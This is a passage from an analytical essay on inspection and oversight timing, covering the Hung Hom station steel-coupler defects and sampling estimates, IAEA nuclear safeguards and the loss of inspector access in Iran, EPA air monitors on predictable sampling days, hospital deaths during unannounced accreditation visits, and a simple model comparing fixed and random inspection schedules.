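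Jason Poon, whose company poured the concrete, said he had watched workers cutting bars since August 2015 and had warned managers at Leighton and MTR, who denied it. He first complained in writing in January 2017, during a payment dispute with Leighton. Leighton gave its investigator one week and never asked Poon for the photographs he said he had. MTR reviewed the records in February and concluded that the steel was in order, although the review's author knew some records were missing. Poon later said he had destroyed the photographs at Leighton's request, which Leighton denied.

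Cutting was not always harmful. Some bars had about twice as many threads as others, and workers who ran out of the short-threaded kind sometimes trimmed the long-threaded kind to match. A trimmed bar can still make a sound joint. An inspector could have told harmless cuts from harmful ones before the pour by checking whether the bar was in its coupler.

Leighton also changed some of the connections without the government's approval. In the tunnels and sidings, it replaced many overlapping bars with couplers to keep temporary routes through the site open, and it kept no proper records of how workers had fitted them. It also broke down the top of the station's east wall by about half a metre and ran continuous bars where the approved design had couplers. At three joints in the northern tunnels, where Leighton's work met another contractor's, workers tried to fit bars with straight threads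 into couplers with tapered ones. An inspector should have noticed this before the pour, but MTR learned of it only after water seeped through one joint and cracks appeared in another.

### Reconstructing the joints from a sample

In December 2018 MTR proposed opening parts of the station box to check the steel inside, and the government agreed. Tsang and Yau report in *MTR Corporation to dig up platforms at Hung Hom station* that there were 80 places to open. Of these, 24 were joints between the upper slab and the walls, where engineers wanted to compare the steel with the drawings. At eight of these joints, the steel did not match the drawings. The other 56 were random locations, 28 in each slab, for measuring couplers. Nobody opened the walls themselves, because the reviewers found the inspection records for the walls satisfactory.

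At the random locations, the investigators examined 201 connections and got usable measurements from 183. To pass, a bar could have no more than two full threads showing and had to reach at least 40 millimetres into its coupler. The investigators measured this depth with ultrasound. After the police measured some bars directly and found serious discrepancies, MTR and the government allowed for an error of 3 millimetres and accepted any reading of 37 millimetres or more.

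Forty-eight of the 183 connections failed, or 26%. In ten of these, the bar had been cut short, was not in the coupler, or both. Five of the ten bars had been cut, and two of those five were in their couplers. The other 38 failures were mostly bars that workers had not screwed in far enough. In January 2019, with the work still under way, Yau's *Hung Hom station remains safe despite defective platform steel bars* had reported a failure rate of 40% in the early results, considerably higher than the rate for the full sample.

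MTR then had to decide what the sample implied about joints nobody had seen. It did not simply assume that 26% of them were defective, because a sample can be lucky. The method it used, worked out with statisticians at the University of Hong Kong, allowed for this with a 95% confidence level. If k of n sampled joints fail, the cautious estimate is the failure rate p at which a sample would contain so few failures only 5% of the time:

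P(X ≤ k) = 0.05, where X is the number of failures among n joints that each fail with probability p.

This gave 36.6% for the upper slab and 33.2% for the lower one. The two figures match 25 failures among the 90 joints measured in the upper slab and 23 among the 93 in the lower. The engineers then reduced the calculated strength of the connections by the same percentages, which amounts to treating every failed joint as having no strength. Since most failures were bars that were partly screwed in, this added a second and larger margin of safety.

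In some places the wall ended in a beam, and the couplers sat inside the slab with a bar entering from each side. Either side could be defective, and the sample from these places was small, so MTR used a reduction of 68.3%. It applied the same figure to Area A, at one end of the station, without opening any concrete there, assuming the workmanship was similar.

Statisticians for the government and for Leighton disagreed about the method. Mike Glover, an engineer MTR called as a witness, used other calculations that put the failure rate at 12% for single joints and 23% for double ones. The second rate follows from the first, because the probability that both sides of a double joint are sound is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%.

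### Seven hundred bars and 1,900 couplers

The government had also appointed a team of three former officials as expert advisers. According to Yau and Tsang of the *South China Morning Post*, the advisers estimated in their final report that 700 bars (3.3%) in the whole station had been shortened and 1,900 couplers (8.9%) were unconnected.

Dividing each number by its percentage gives about 21,200 for the bars and 21,300 for the couplers, so both percentages are shares of the same total of roughly 21,000 connections. These are presumably the slab connections that the random sample represented. Yau and Tsang describe the 3.3% as a share of all the bars on site, which cannot be right. FactWire's *Couplers ordered doubles the amount stated in Shatin-Central Link project contract* traced about 317,000 couplers in the order records, although some forms may be duplicates, and 700 is only about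 0.2% of that.

The advisers' percentages are higher than those in the sample. Of the 183 bars sampled, five were cut (2.7%) and eight were outside their couplers (4.4%, about half the advisers' figure of 8.9%). The advisers probably weighted the results or added an allowance for chance. The Commission, by contrast, concluded that workers had cut no more than 2% to 3% of the bars. The sample alone cannot support such a firm limit, because a true rate of 5% could plausibly produce five cut bars in 183. But the Commission had other evidence, including witnesses who together had seen about five incidents over several months.

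### Safe or compliant

The Commission first announced in February 2019 that it was sure the station box was safe, while the investigators were still opening the concrete. The government acknowledged that this eased its concerns but expected more than just safety, according to The Construction Index's *Report released on Hong Kong rail problems*. In July 2019, MTR's report on the openings proposed strengthening parts of the station to meet the building code's safety level. A task force that included the expert advisers endorsed it. The Commission therefore had to consider whether a structure that falls short of the code can still be safe.

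Three of the four engineers who testified in January 2020 thought it could, and that this one was safe as it stood. They wanted to judge the structure by its actual loads and materials. At the walls, the bottom of the upper slab is always under compression, so the couplers there matter little to its strength. They argued that a bar with seven threads engaged, about 32 millimetres, was strong enough even though it failed MTR's test. The concrete was also stronger than the design required. The box had borne its heaviest loads during construction without visible distress, and trains and passengers would add less than 10%. Even the unauthorised continuous bars at the top of the east wall were an improvement, because they replaced couplers that might have been defective.

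James Lau, the engineer called by the government, replied that the code sets the level of safety Hong Kong has agreed to require. He did not dispute the strength of partly engaged couplers, but said they could stretch permanently and let small cracks form. The other three thought such cracks unlikely and harmless. The four also disagreed about the vertical steel links inside the slabs. Lau assumed that workers had left out the links wherever the investigators had not found them. Site photographs showed links, but the Commission could not be certain that the photographs showed the right places.

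Much of the argument was about how to treat joints that nobody had seen. Several engineering firms agreed that the top steel of the upper slab had at least 40% spare capacity where the slab meets the walls. If that means the slab needs at most 60% of its designed strength there, a reduction of 36.6% is tolerable because 63.4% remains, but a reduction of 68.3% is too large because it leaves less than a third. Glover's 23% would leave 77%, which is ample. On this rough calculation, whether the double joints in Area A needed repair depended on the choice of statistical method. MTR strengthened them along about 65 metres, although nobody had opened the concrete there to check them for faults.

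In March 2020 the Commission concluded that the station would be safe and fit for purpose with the strengthening in place, and all four engineers agreed. This conclusion is narrower than the one the Commission had reached a year earlier, and it leaves open whether the strengthening was necessary.

A later audit can assess a structure's safety more easily than the compliance of each joint. Safety depends on the combined strength of many bars, which a sample can estimate, and on how the structure has behaved under load. Confirming that Leighton made every joint as specified would require checking each one, and the investigators had measured fewer than one in a hundred of the 21,000. Even if all 183 had passed, the same 95% method would have allowed for a failure rate of 1.6%, or about 340 bad joints in unknown places. The strengthening doesn't show that the original joints complied either,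 because it added new steel and thicker concrete so that the structure as a whole would meet the code, and left most of those joints as they were.

Inspections before the pour would have left some questions open. The manufacturer allowed two threads to show, but some of its instructions also required the two bars to touch inside the coupler. The engineers showed that a joint could meet the first requirement and fail the second. Inspectors also had to count threads underground by artificial light. A signed form for every joint would have shown that the joint met the inspector's rule, but Lau demanded more.

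### The cost of looking early and looking late

The record is better for comparing work and time than money. Inspecting after the pour meant opening up the station in 80 places, and it took about seven months from proposal to report. Strengthening work then continued into mid-2020. It included drilling new bars into about another 60 metres of the east wall, where one engineer warned that the drills might cut sound steel. The Commission sat for twenty months. Much of its work arose from missing records and doubtful joints, though some concerned management and would have been useful anyway.

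The railway also opened later, partly for this reason. The South China Morning Post reported that the missing forms could cause a further delay. When the Commission published its final report, The Standard's *Hung Hom station safe to use* reported that one line through the station was expected to open fully at the end of 2021 and the other in early 2022.

Inspection before the pour is cheap by comparison. If each hold point takes HK$5,000 of staff time, an invented but plausible figure, the 1,479 inspections in the table would cost about HK$7.4 million. Doubling this to allow for the station box gives about HK$15 million, or 0.2% of the HK$8 billion that the government paid MTR to manage the whole link. MTR's duties included supervising the work, so the government had in effect already paid for these inspections.

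The larger burden of a hold point is the waiting, which falls on the contractor. Leighton's contract gave it a share of any saving below a target cost, so it stood to gain from a faster pour. The comparison also assumes that inspectors would have caught the faults. They did visit the slabs, yet a quarter of the sampled joints were defective. Attending every inspection would have been of limited use without more time, better light and a separate check of each layer of steel.

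The Commission recommended changes to inspection forms, the handling of couplers and staff training, and the use of digital models of the structure as built. It criticised MTR for failing to use available technology to record inspections as they happened. By March 2020, MTR and the government had carried out many of the recommendations in the Commission's interim report.

The Commission first proposed sensors to detect movement in the finished station. Engineers warned that such sensitive instruments could set off false alarms, so the Commission recommended regular visual inspections instead, for perhaps five years. According to the Legislative Council (2021), five years of on-site monitoring began in April 2021. The monitoring covers the structure, groundwater and seepage, and includes inspections at critical places where the construction records are insufficient.

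## Nuclear safeguards: detecting a diversion before a weapon can be made

A state that plans to build a nuclear weapon does not tell inspectors, so they have to estimate how quickly it could finish one and visit often enough to detect the attempt before it succeeds. The state is the agent here, and its constraint comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire such weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear material.

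Several bodies share the overseer's work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance but cannot enforce it. Its 35-state Board of Governors can find a state in breach of its obligations and report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or order military action.

### The fastest route to a weapon

As Larrimore (2012) notes in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, the standard agreement between the IAEA and a treaty member gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for purposes unknown, so inspectors need not prove what the state wants it for. The current Safeguards Glossary, which the IAEA published in 2022, defines the other terms:

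- A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope.
- Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn the material into the finished metal parts of a weapon.
- Detection time is the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the path.

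The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture, but a skilled designer could make a weapon with less. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) puts the plutonium needed for a 20-kiloton weapon at 3 to 6 kg, depending on the maker's technical skill. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the IAEA, which is already short of money, would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure.

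The table sets the current conversion times beside the agency's inspection goals, meaning the longest it aims to leave a large diversion undetected.

| Material | Conversion time | Inspection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
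| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals come from the 2001 edition of the glossary (IAEA, 2002) and applied in states where the IAEA had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity. The 2022 edition no longer lists them among its safeguards concepts because the IAEA now sets targets state by state, but critics still judge the agency by them. The definition of detection time has changed too. In the 2001 edition it was a limit for the overseer, the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and the IAEA wanted it to roughly match the conversion time. It is now an estimate of how much time the agent's route allows.

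### A month to find what takes ten days to use

Suppose inspectors check a store of plutonium metal on day 0, and the state removes 8 kg the next day. It could finish making weapon parts between day 8 and day 11. The inspectors return on day 30 and find the metal gone, about three weeks too late.

Cochran checked the conversion time for metal against the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. He worked out from production and shipping dates that Los Alamos must have made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less. He called the one-month goal puzzling. One reason for the goal may be that it covers both metal and compounds, and the slowest compounds take three weeks to convert.

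So far this leaves out the time needed to analyse the result and act on it. If the state diverts material just after a visit, the timing condition from the first section becomes

T + D + R ≤ C

where T is the interval between visits, D the detection delay, R the response time and C the conversion time. Strictly, the state also needs some days to move the material and assemble the weapon, which the conversion time excludes.

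We can take D to be a week, which *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives as the time for a full inventory of a large plant, though counting a few pieces of metal would be much quicker. R covers several steps. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), the director general reports a breach to the Board, the Board calls on the state to put it right and informs the Security Council, and the Council decides what to do. In September 2026, the Board voted to refer Iran to the Council eight days after an IAEA report on the country, according to *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026). If diplomacy then works within a month, which is optimistic, D and R add up to 45 days.

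These delays alone exceed the longest conversion time by 35 days for metal and 24 days for compounds, so no schedule, even continuous inspection, can satisfy the condition for either. Used reactor fuel would need a visit every 45 days instead of every 90, and low-enriched uranium every 320 days instead of every 365. These results assume that the state works as slowly as the table allows. If it works as fast as the table allows, diplomacy comes too late for used fuel as well, and low-enriched uranium needs a visit every 45 days.

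A military response could be faster than a diplomatic one. If a government could discover the loss and attack within three days, weekly inspections would be enough for metal. An attack could also destroy a finished weapon, so the point of no return for bombing comes later than the one for diplomacy. But the attacker has to know where the material is. Diverted material is no longer where the inspectors last saw it, and it could be hard to find because eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up only about half a litre.

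Cochran concluded in 2005 that the one-month goal is longer than any cautious estimate of the conversion time, yet too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the IAEA's staff and Board to finish their reports. More frequent visits solve only the first problem. The alternative is to lengthen the time a state needs to make a weapon by keeping it from holding material it could use so quickly. Kuperman and colleagues similarly argued that the world should build no more plants that enrich uranium or handle separated plutonium until the IAEA can meet its own goals at such plants.

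### Goals missed, and goals met on paper

Their argument is about measurement as well as timing. A plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium holds the plutonium as liquid and powder in miles of pipe, so inspectors can't count it piece by piece. Instead, they compare the amount that went in with the total of what came out and what is left, and the two figures never quite match.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the IAEA wants false alarms no more than 5% of the time, it must ignore any shortfall below 1.645σ. For a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, the real loss must be another 1.645σ larger, so the smallest loss the agency can reliably detect is 3.29σ. For a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of used fuel with an uncertainty of 1%, Kuperman and colleagues put this at 246 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 30 bombs. That corresponds to a σ of about 75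 kg. If the state took a single significant quantity, the probability of an alarm from the accounts alone would be about 6%, barely more than the 5% if it took nothing.

Losses of this size have occurred, apparently without any diversion. In 2005 the operator of THORP, a British plant of this kind, discovered that a pipe had leaked solution containing 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounts first showed an anomaly eight months after the leak began. European inspectors, who had the same one-month goal as the IAEA, had noticed nothing. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium stuck to the inside of the sealed work cabinets, and by 1994 the accounts were off by about 69 kg. The operator at first refused to cut the cabinets open. It later spent $100 million removing and replacing old cabinets, and in November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg, which is still more than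 a significant quantity.

Inspectors who treat every such shortfall as theft will usually be wrong, but if they wait until they are sure, they miss the deadline by months or years.

Only about 25 of these difficult plants existed worldwide when Kuperman and colleagues wrote. Most of the facilities the IAEA inspects are reactors, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) gives the agency's results for 2000, when it inspected 276 facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, much of it inside used fuel. The agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of these facilities and partly met them at another 7%. Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, stresses that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion.

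Meeting the goal also does not prove that the IAEA would have caught a diversion. The agency counts the goal as met if its inspectors did the required work on time and resolved any anomalies within the set limits. In 2000 they did so at all 38 conversion and fuel-fabrication plants. This shows that inspectors followed the schedule, but the probability of detecting a loss also depends on σ. By 2010 the IAEA's annual report no longer gave separate results for timeliness, and the 2015 report gave no results on goal attainment.

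### What the agency's defenders reply

One reply is that safeguards also deter. The objective in the standard agreement includes deterrence through the risk of early detection, and a state may decide against diversion even if inspectors would probably detect it too late. This is plausible but hard to test, and the IAEA describes the level of deterrence as essentially non-quantifiable. Late detection also deters less here than it would in tax enforcement, because deterrence requires a penalty, and other countries may hesitate to punish a state that already has a bomb when they find out.

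Late results can also reassure other states. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nothing was missing than on deterrence. A neighbouring state that learns in June that all the plutonium is still in place has less reason to start its own weapons program, even though the news would have come too late to stop a diversion in May.

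A stronger reply is that the conversion times assume the state has already built all the plants it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. Few states have done any of this. For the rest, going from diversion to weapon could take much longer, and the one-month goal might be strict enough.

But a careful state would make its preparations before it touched the material. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, crude plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. A state could have the plant running four to six months after starting construction and produce the first 10 kg of metal about a week later. Inspectors who spot the construction gain months of warning. If they miss it, they will find all the fuel in its pond at every count until the plant is ready. Once the state removes the fuel, the time left is closer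 to a week than to the three months of the inspection goal.

After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, the IAEA began to look for such preparations. In 1997 it drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it. It also moved from judging each facility separately to judging the state as a whole, which it calls the state-level concept. Its analysts work out plausible ways the state could obtain enough material for a weapon, then set targets for detecting each step. For example, a state might divert used fuel, extract the plutonium at a declared plant and make the metal at a hidden one. A hidden building might give an earlier warning than missing plutonium, as small organisms gave an earlier warning than the trout in the lake described in the first section.

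This approach can justify longer intervals between visits. If a state has no plant that could process diverted fuel, it would need longer than the conversion time in the table to convert that fuel, and the IAEA can use its inspectors' time elsewhere. The agency allows longer intervals only after concluding that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, including any that the state might not have declared. For 2024 it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

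Kuperman and colleagues object that longer intervals between visits are safe only if the IAEA can find every hidden plant, and if the state cannot send its material abroad for processing. Some plants would be very hard to find. By one estimate that Cochran quotes, a centrifuge plant enriching about a bomb's worth of uranium a year would fill about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court, and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Relaxing monthly visits to declared sites therefore means relying on a search for hidden plants whose chance of success nobody can measure well. The objection doesn't show that the state-level approach is wrong, though, since the monthly visits would not reveal a hidden plant either.

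### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

After inspectors weigh and sample the contents of a container, they can seal it. They can also leave cameras recording a fuel pond or storage hall. If the seal is intact when they return and the recordings show nothing unusual, the earlier measurement is still valid and they don't need to repeat it. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

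Seals and cameras preserve evidence, but inspectors may not see it until their next visit. If they collect the recordings once a month, a theft on the second day takes four weeks to discover. Cameras can shorten the delay by transmitting their data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, if the state permits it. A large reprocessing plant also has too many pipes, valves and tanks to watch them all.

A gap in the record can have an innocent cause, such as a power cut or a worker who knocks off a seal. The IAEA treats a lost or damaged seal as a possible anomaly, and inspectors can often deal with it by remeasuring the container's contents. They then know what it holds now, which may be enough if nothing is missing.

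An inspection cannot always show what has happened since the last one. If inspectors lose sight of a store for six months and then find 5 kg less plutonium than before, they have no recording of the door and must rely on the state's own records, which it may have falsified. Even a store that appears full can mislead, because a state can borrow material from another site during an inspection or replace missing material with dummies. A gap at one site therefore weakens what inspectors know about others. Nuclear material can be moved, so a missed check is harder to make up for later than at Hung Hom, where the concrete could still be broken open to examine the steel.

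### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows why checks need to be more frequent as the agent gets faster. In 2012, outside analysts estimated that Iran needed two to four months to turn its low-enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Inspectors were then visiting about every two weeks, so they could expect to notice in time. A study cited by Kuperman and colleagues calculated that twelve times as many centrifuges would cut the time to two weeks, in which case a visit every two weeks might come too late. By June 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapon designers prefer, and inspectors were at its facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

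On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States later joined the attacks, which lasted twelve days in all. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. It later readmitted inspectors to some undamaged sites but has kept them out of every facility that was hit. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April.

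By November 2025 the IAEA had reported losing continuity of knowledge over the declared material at the affected sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reported that Iran also owed the agency a special report on the material's location and condition. The agency still had no such account by November 13, 2026, according to its report of that date and news coverage of it.

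| Material or site | Last seen by inspectors | Inference or claim since then |
|---|---|---|
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% | Before June 13, 2025 | Much of it may be in tunnels at Isfahan |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium | Before June 13, 2025 | Whereabouts unknown |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Before June 13, 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels |
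| Research reactor and other undamaged sites in Tehran | Autumn 2025 or later | No access in the latest reporting period |
| Bushehr power reactor | September 2026 | Iran says inspectors returned around early November |

The first figure is less certain than it looks. The IAEA calculated it for the period just before the war, so it doesn't measure how much uranium survived. In June 2026, the agency said in a document that it could give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts (quoted in JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, 2026).

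Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, is the source of the belief that much of the stockpile is at Isfahan. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that he said in March that his agency believed a significant amount was in the tunnels there. By June he was speaking of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had stayed where it was, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). He may well be right, but no inspector has gone in to check. Iran's foreign ministry made the claim of a November visit to Bushehr, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

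At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. It counts as highly enriched, so the goal was to check it every month. By November 13, 2026, inspectors had not seen it for 17 months. The IAEA had already called the check "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" in June, in a report quoted by Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*

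It is unclear how close this puts Iran to a weapon. If the uranium is in a compound, the table gives one to three weeks for making weapon parts, assuming the state has every plant and non-nuclear part ready. Iran may also want to enrich the uranium further, which requires working centrifuges. The plants that inspectors knew are destroyed or badly damaged, so how soon Iran could make a weapon depends largely on the one they have never seen. The agency says it does not know where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

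In November, the IAEA concluded that it could not rule out a diversion of declared material. This is weaker than finding one, because an inspector without access would have to reach the same conclusion whether Iran had moved its uranium to a secret workshop or left it under the rubble.

The attacks set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, so it would need longer to make a weapon if it has no other working plant. They also ended almost daily inspections and prevented the first visit to the new plant. Whether the setback was worth the loss of inspections depends on how much capacity survived, which those inspections would have helped to establish.

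Iran's ambassador told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was physically impossible. Iran has also argued that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Military action followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026. A state that expects inspections to help someone choose targets has a reason to refuse them even if it has nothing to hide, though a state that is hiding something would make the same complaint. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

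The formal response has been slow. On June 10, 2026, the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand information and access from Iran (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). It referred Iran to the Security Council on September 9, almost fifteen months after inspectors lost access. After the Board referred Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association considers such action unlikely. Faster detection would therefore currently make little difference to the Council's response.

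Other governments might still act on better information, and the United States has offered $20 million to anyone who provides it. Grossi says his inspectors are ready to return at short notice. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that he has asked Iran to consider gradual measures that would let them return.

The inspectors' return would not by itself restore their knowledge of the stockpile. If they entered the tunnels and found 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. The bombing might have scattered it, or Iran might have taken it away, and the inspectors would have no unbroken record from seals and cameras to help them tell which.

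## Inspections whose timing the inspected party can predict

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and every county has to keep within the limits. Most monitors collect the particles on a filter that a technician has to fit, remove and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites take a sample on only one day in six, and at the end of each year it publishes the next year's sampling dates on its website.

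### Cleaner air on sampling days

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. The satellite passes at about 10:30 each morning and records how much sunlight particles in the air block, in squares ten kilometres wide. Particle levels around these sites were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Levels did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

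The gap was largest where counties were most at risk of penalties. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter controls on its factories, and its state can lose federal highway money. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Zou found no gap when the level had been far below the limit.

He tested the main alternative explanations. Weekly traffic patterns can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week equally often over six weeks. Adjusting for weather, season and site left the estimate unchanged. Anything else that happened to follow the six-day calendar should also affect places with no incentive to game it, but sites that sampled every day had no gap on the same dates. Neither did more than 800 monitors of other hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the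 same calendar but are not used to enforce a legal limit. The most persuasive test uses 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed.

When a site closed, pollution rose on what had been its sampling days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on sampling days, with little sign that they made up for it on the days between. The schedule did a little good in this respect, since it made the air cleaner one day in six. The harm was to the measurement. With a gap of 1.6% on five days out of six, the true average is about 1.3% above the sampled one, which could hide a breach of the annual limit only in a county that measured more than 14.8. In the worst months the error would be nearly 6%. (This assumes that pollution at ground level changes in proportion to the satellite's reading, which covers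 the whole column of air.)

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges counties rather than single factories, and a factory manager seldom knows last month's readings. Local officials do know them, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a sampling day. That is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, probably too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These factories run at about 60% of capacity and may be easy to scale back for a day, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock. Zou had no direct evidence that officials asked factories to cut back.

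Sampling more often seems to help. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling one day in six. Moving all of the roughly 600 one-day-in-six sites to daily sampling would therefore add about $12 million a year to the network's annual cost of $48 million. Random dates would in theory cost less than daily sampling but would be awkward for the technicians. The EPA could draw up a random list each January so that they could plan, but local officials might well see it too.

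### Hospitals during an unannounced visit

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

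| | Died within 30 days, visit week | Died within 30 days, other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The adjusted difference accounts for the patients' age, illnesses and similar characteristics. It equals about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in visit weeks, though the interval is wide, from about 25 to 540.

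Hospitals do not choose the week of the visit, and the comparison covers the same hospitals a few weeks apart, so lasting differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the falls in the shuffled data. This is fairly good evidence that something about visit weeks saved lives, but both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

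The study does not show what that something was. Inspectors look at things like hand-washing and medication, yet infections and other measures of patient safety did not change significantly. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School report, the researchers suspected that staff are more vigilant when somebody is watching, but they presented this as speculation. An outside commentator quoted in The Rheumatologist wondered whether hospitals were making a concerted effort to follow safe practices or whether something else was going on. More senior doctors may have been on the wards that week, for example, which the death rates alone could not show.

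The Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week like an inspection week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections, Joint Commission responds to study*. That is hard to do if mortality drops because inspectors are present. Keeping the date secret stops a hospital from preparing for a particular week, but staff still know about the inspection once it starts. Inspectors who want to learn about ordinary weeks therefore need evidence that staff cannot change in the first hour of an inspection, such as last month's records.

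### A ten-day breach and a thirty-day interval

Suppose a breach takes ten days, and the overseer can stop it only while it is under way. She can visit once every thirty days, and we assume for now that she gets results and responds immediately. If the agent knows the dates of her visits, he begins just after one and finishes almost twenty days before the next, so she never catches him in time.

Now let her come at random, with the same small chance on every day and the same average of one visit in thirty days. The expected number of visits during the breach is 10/30. The chance that there are none is e^(−1/3), or 72%, so the chance of catching the agent in time is

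1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 28%,

and it is the same whenever he starts. For a breach that takes b days and visits that come every T days on average, the chance is 1 − e^(−b/T). The table shows the chance of catching a ten-day breach before it ends.

| Average days between visits | Fixed dates, agent picks his moment | Fixed dates, breach begins at any time | Random visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 17% | 15% |
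| 30 | 0% | 33% | 28% |
| 15 | 0% | 67% | 49% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Random visits are better only in the first three rows, and only against an agent who can choose when to start a breach. If he cannot time the breach, as when a machine fails, fixed dates catch more, because random visits sometimes come close together and the later one finds little that is new. Fixed dates also work better once the interval between visits is shorter than the breach, since no breach can then fit between them. A visit every nine days catches every breach even if the agent knows the dates, whereas random visits would have to come every 4.3 days on average to have a 90% chance of catching one. An overseer should therefore use fixed dates if he has enough visits to keep the interval shorter than the breach, which was the aim of the nuclear timeliness goals,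 and randomise otherwise.

In the exporter example from the first section, a result takes three days and acting on it takes another, so only a visit in the first six days of the breach can stop it. These delays reduce the chance that random visits averaging one every thirty days will stop the breach from 28% to 18%. A fixed schedule stops every breach only if the visits are less than six days apart.

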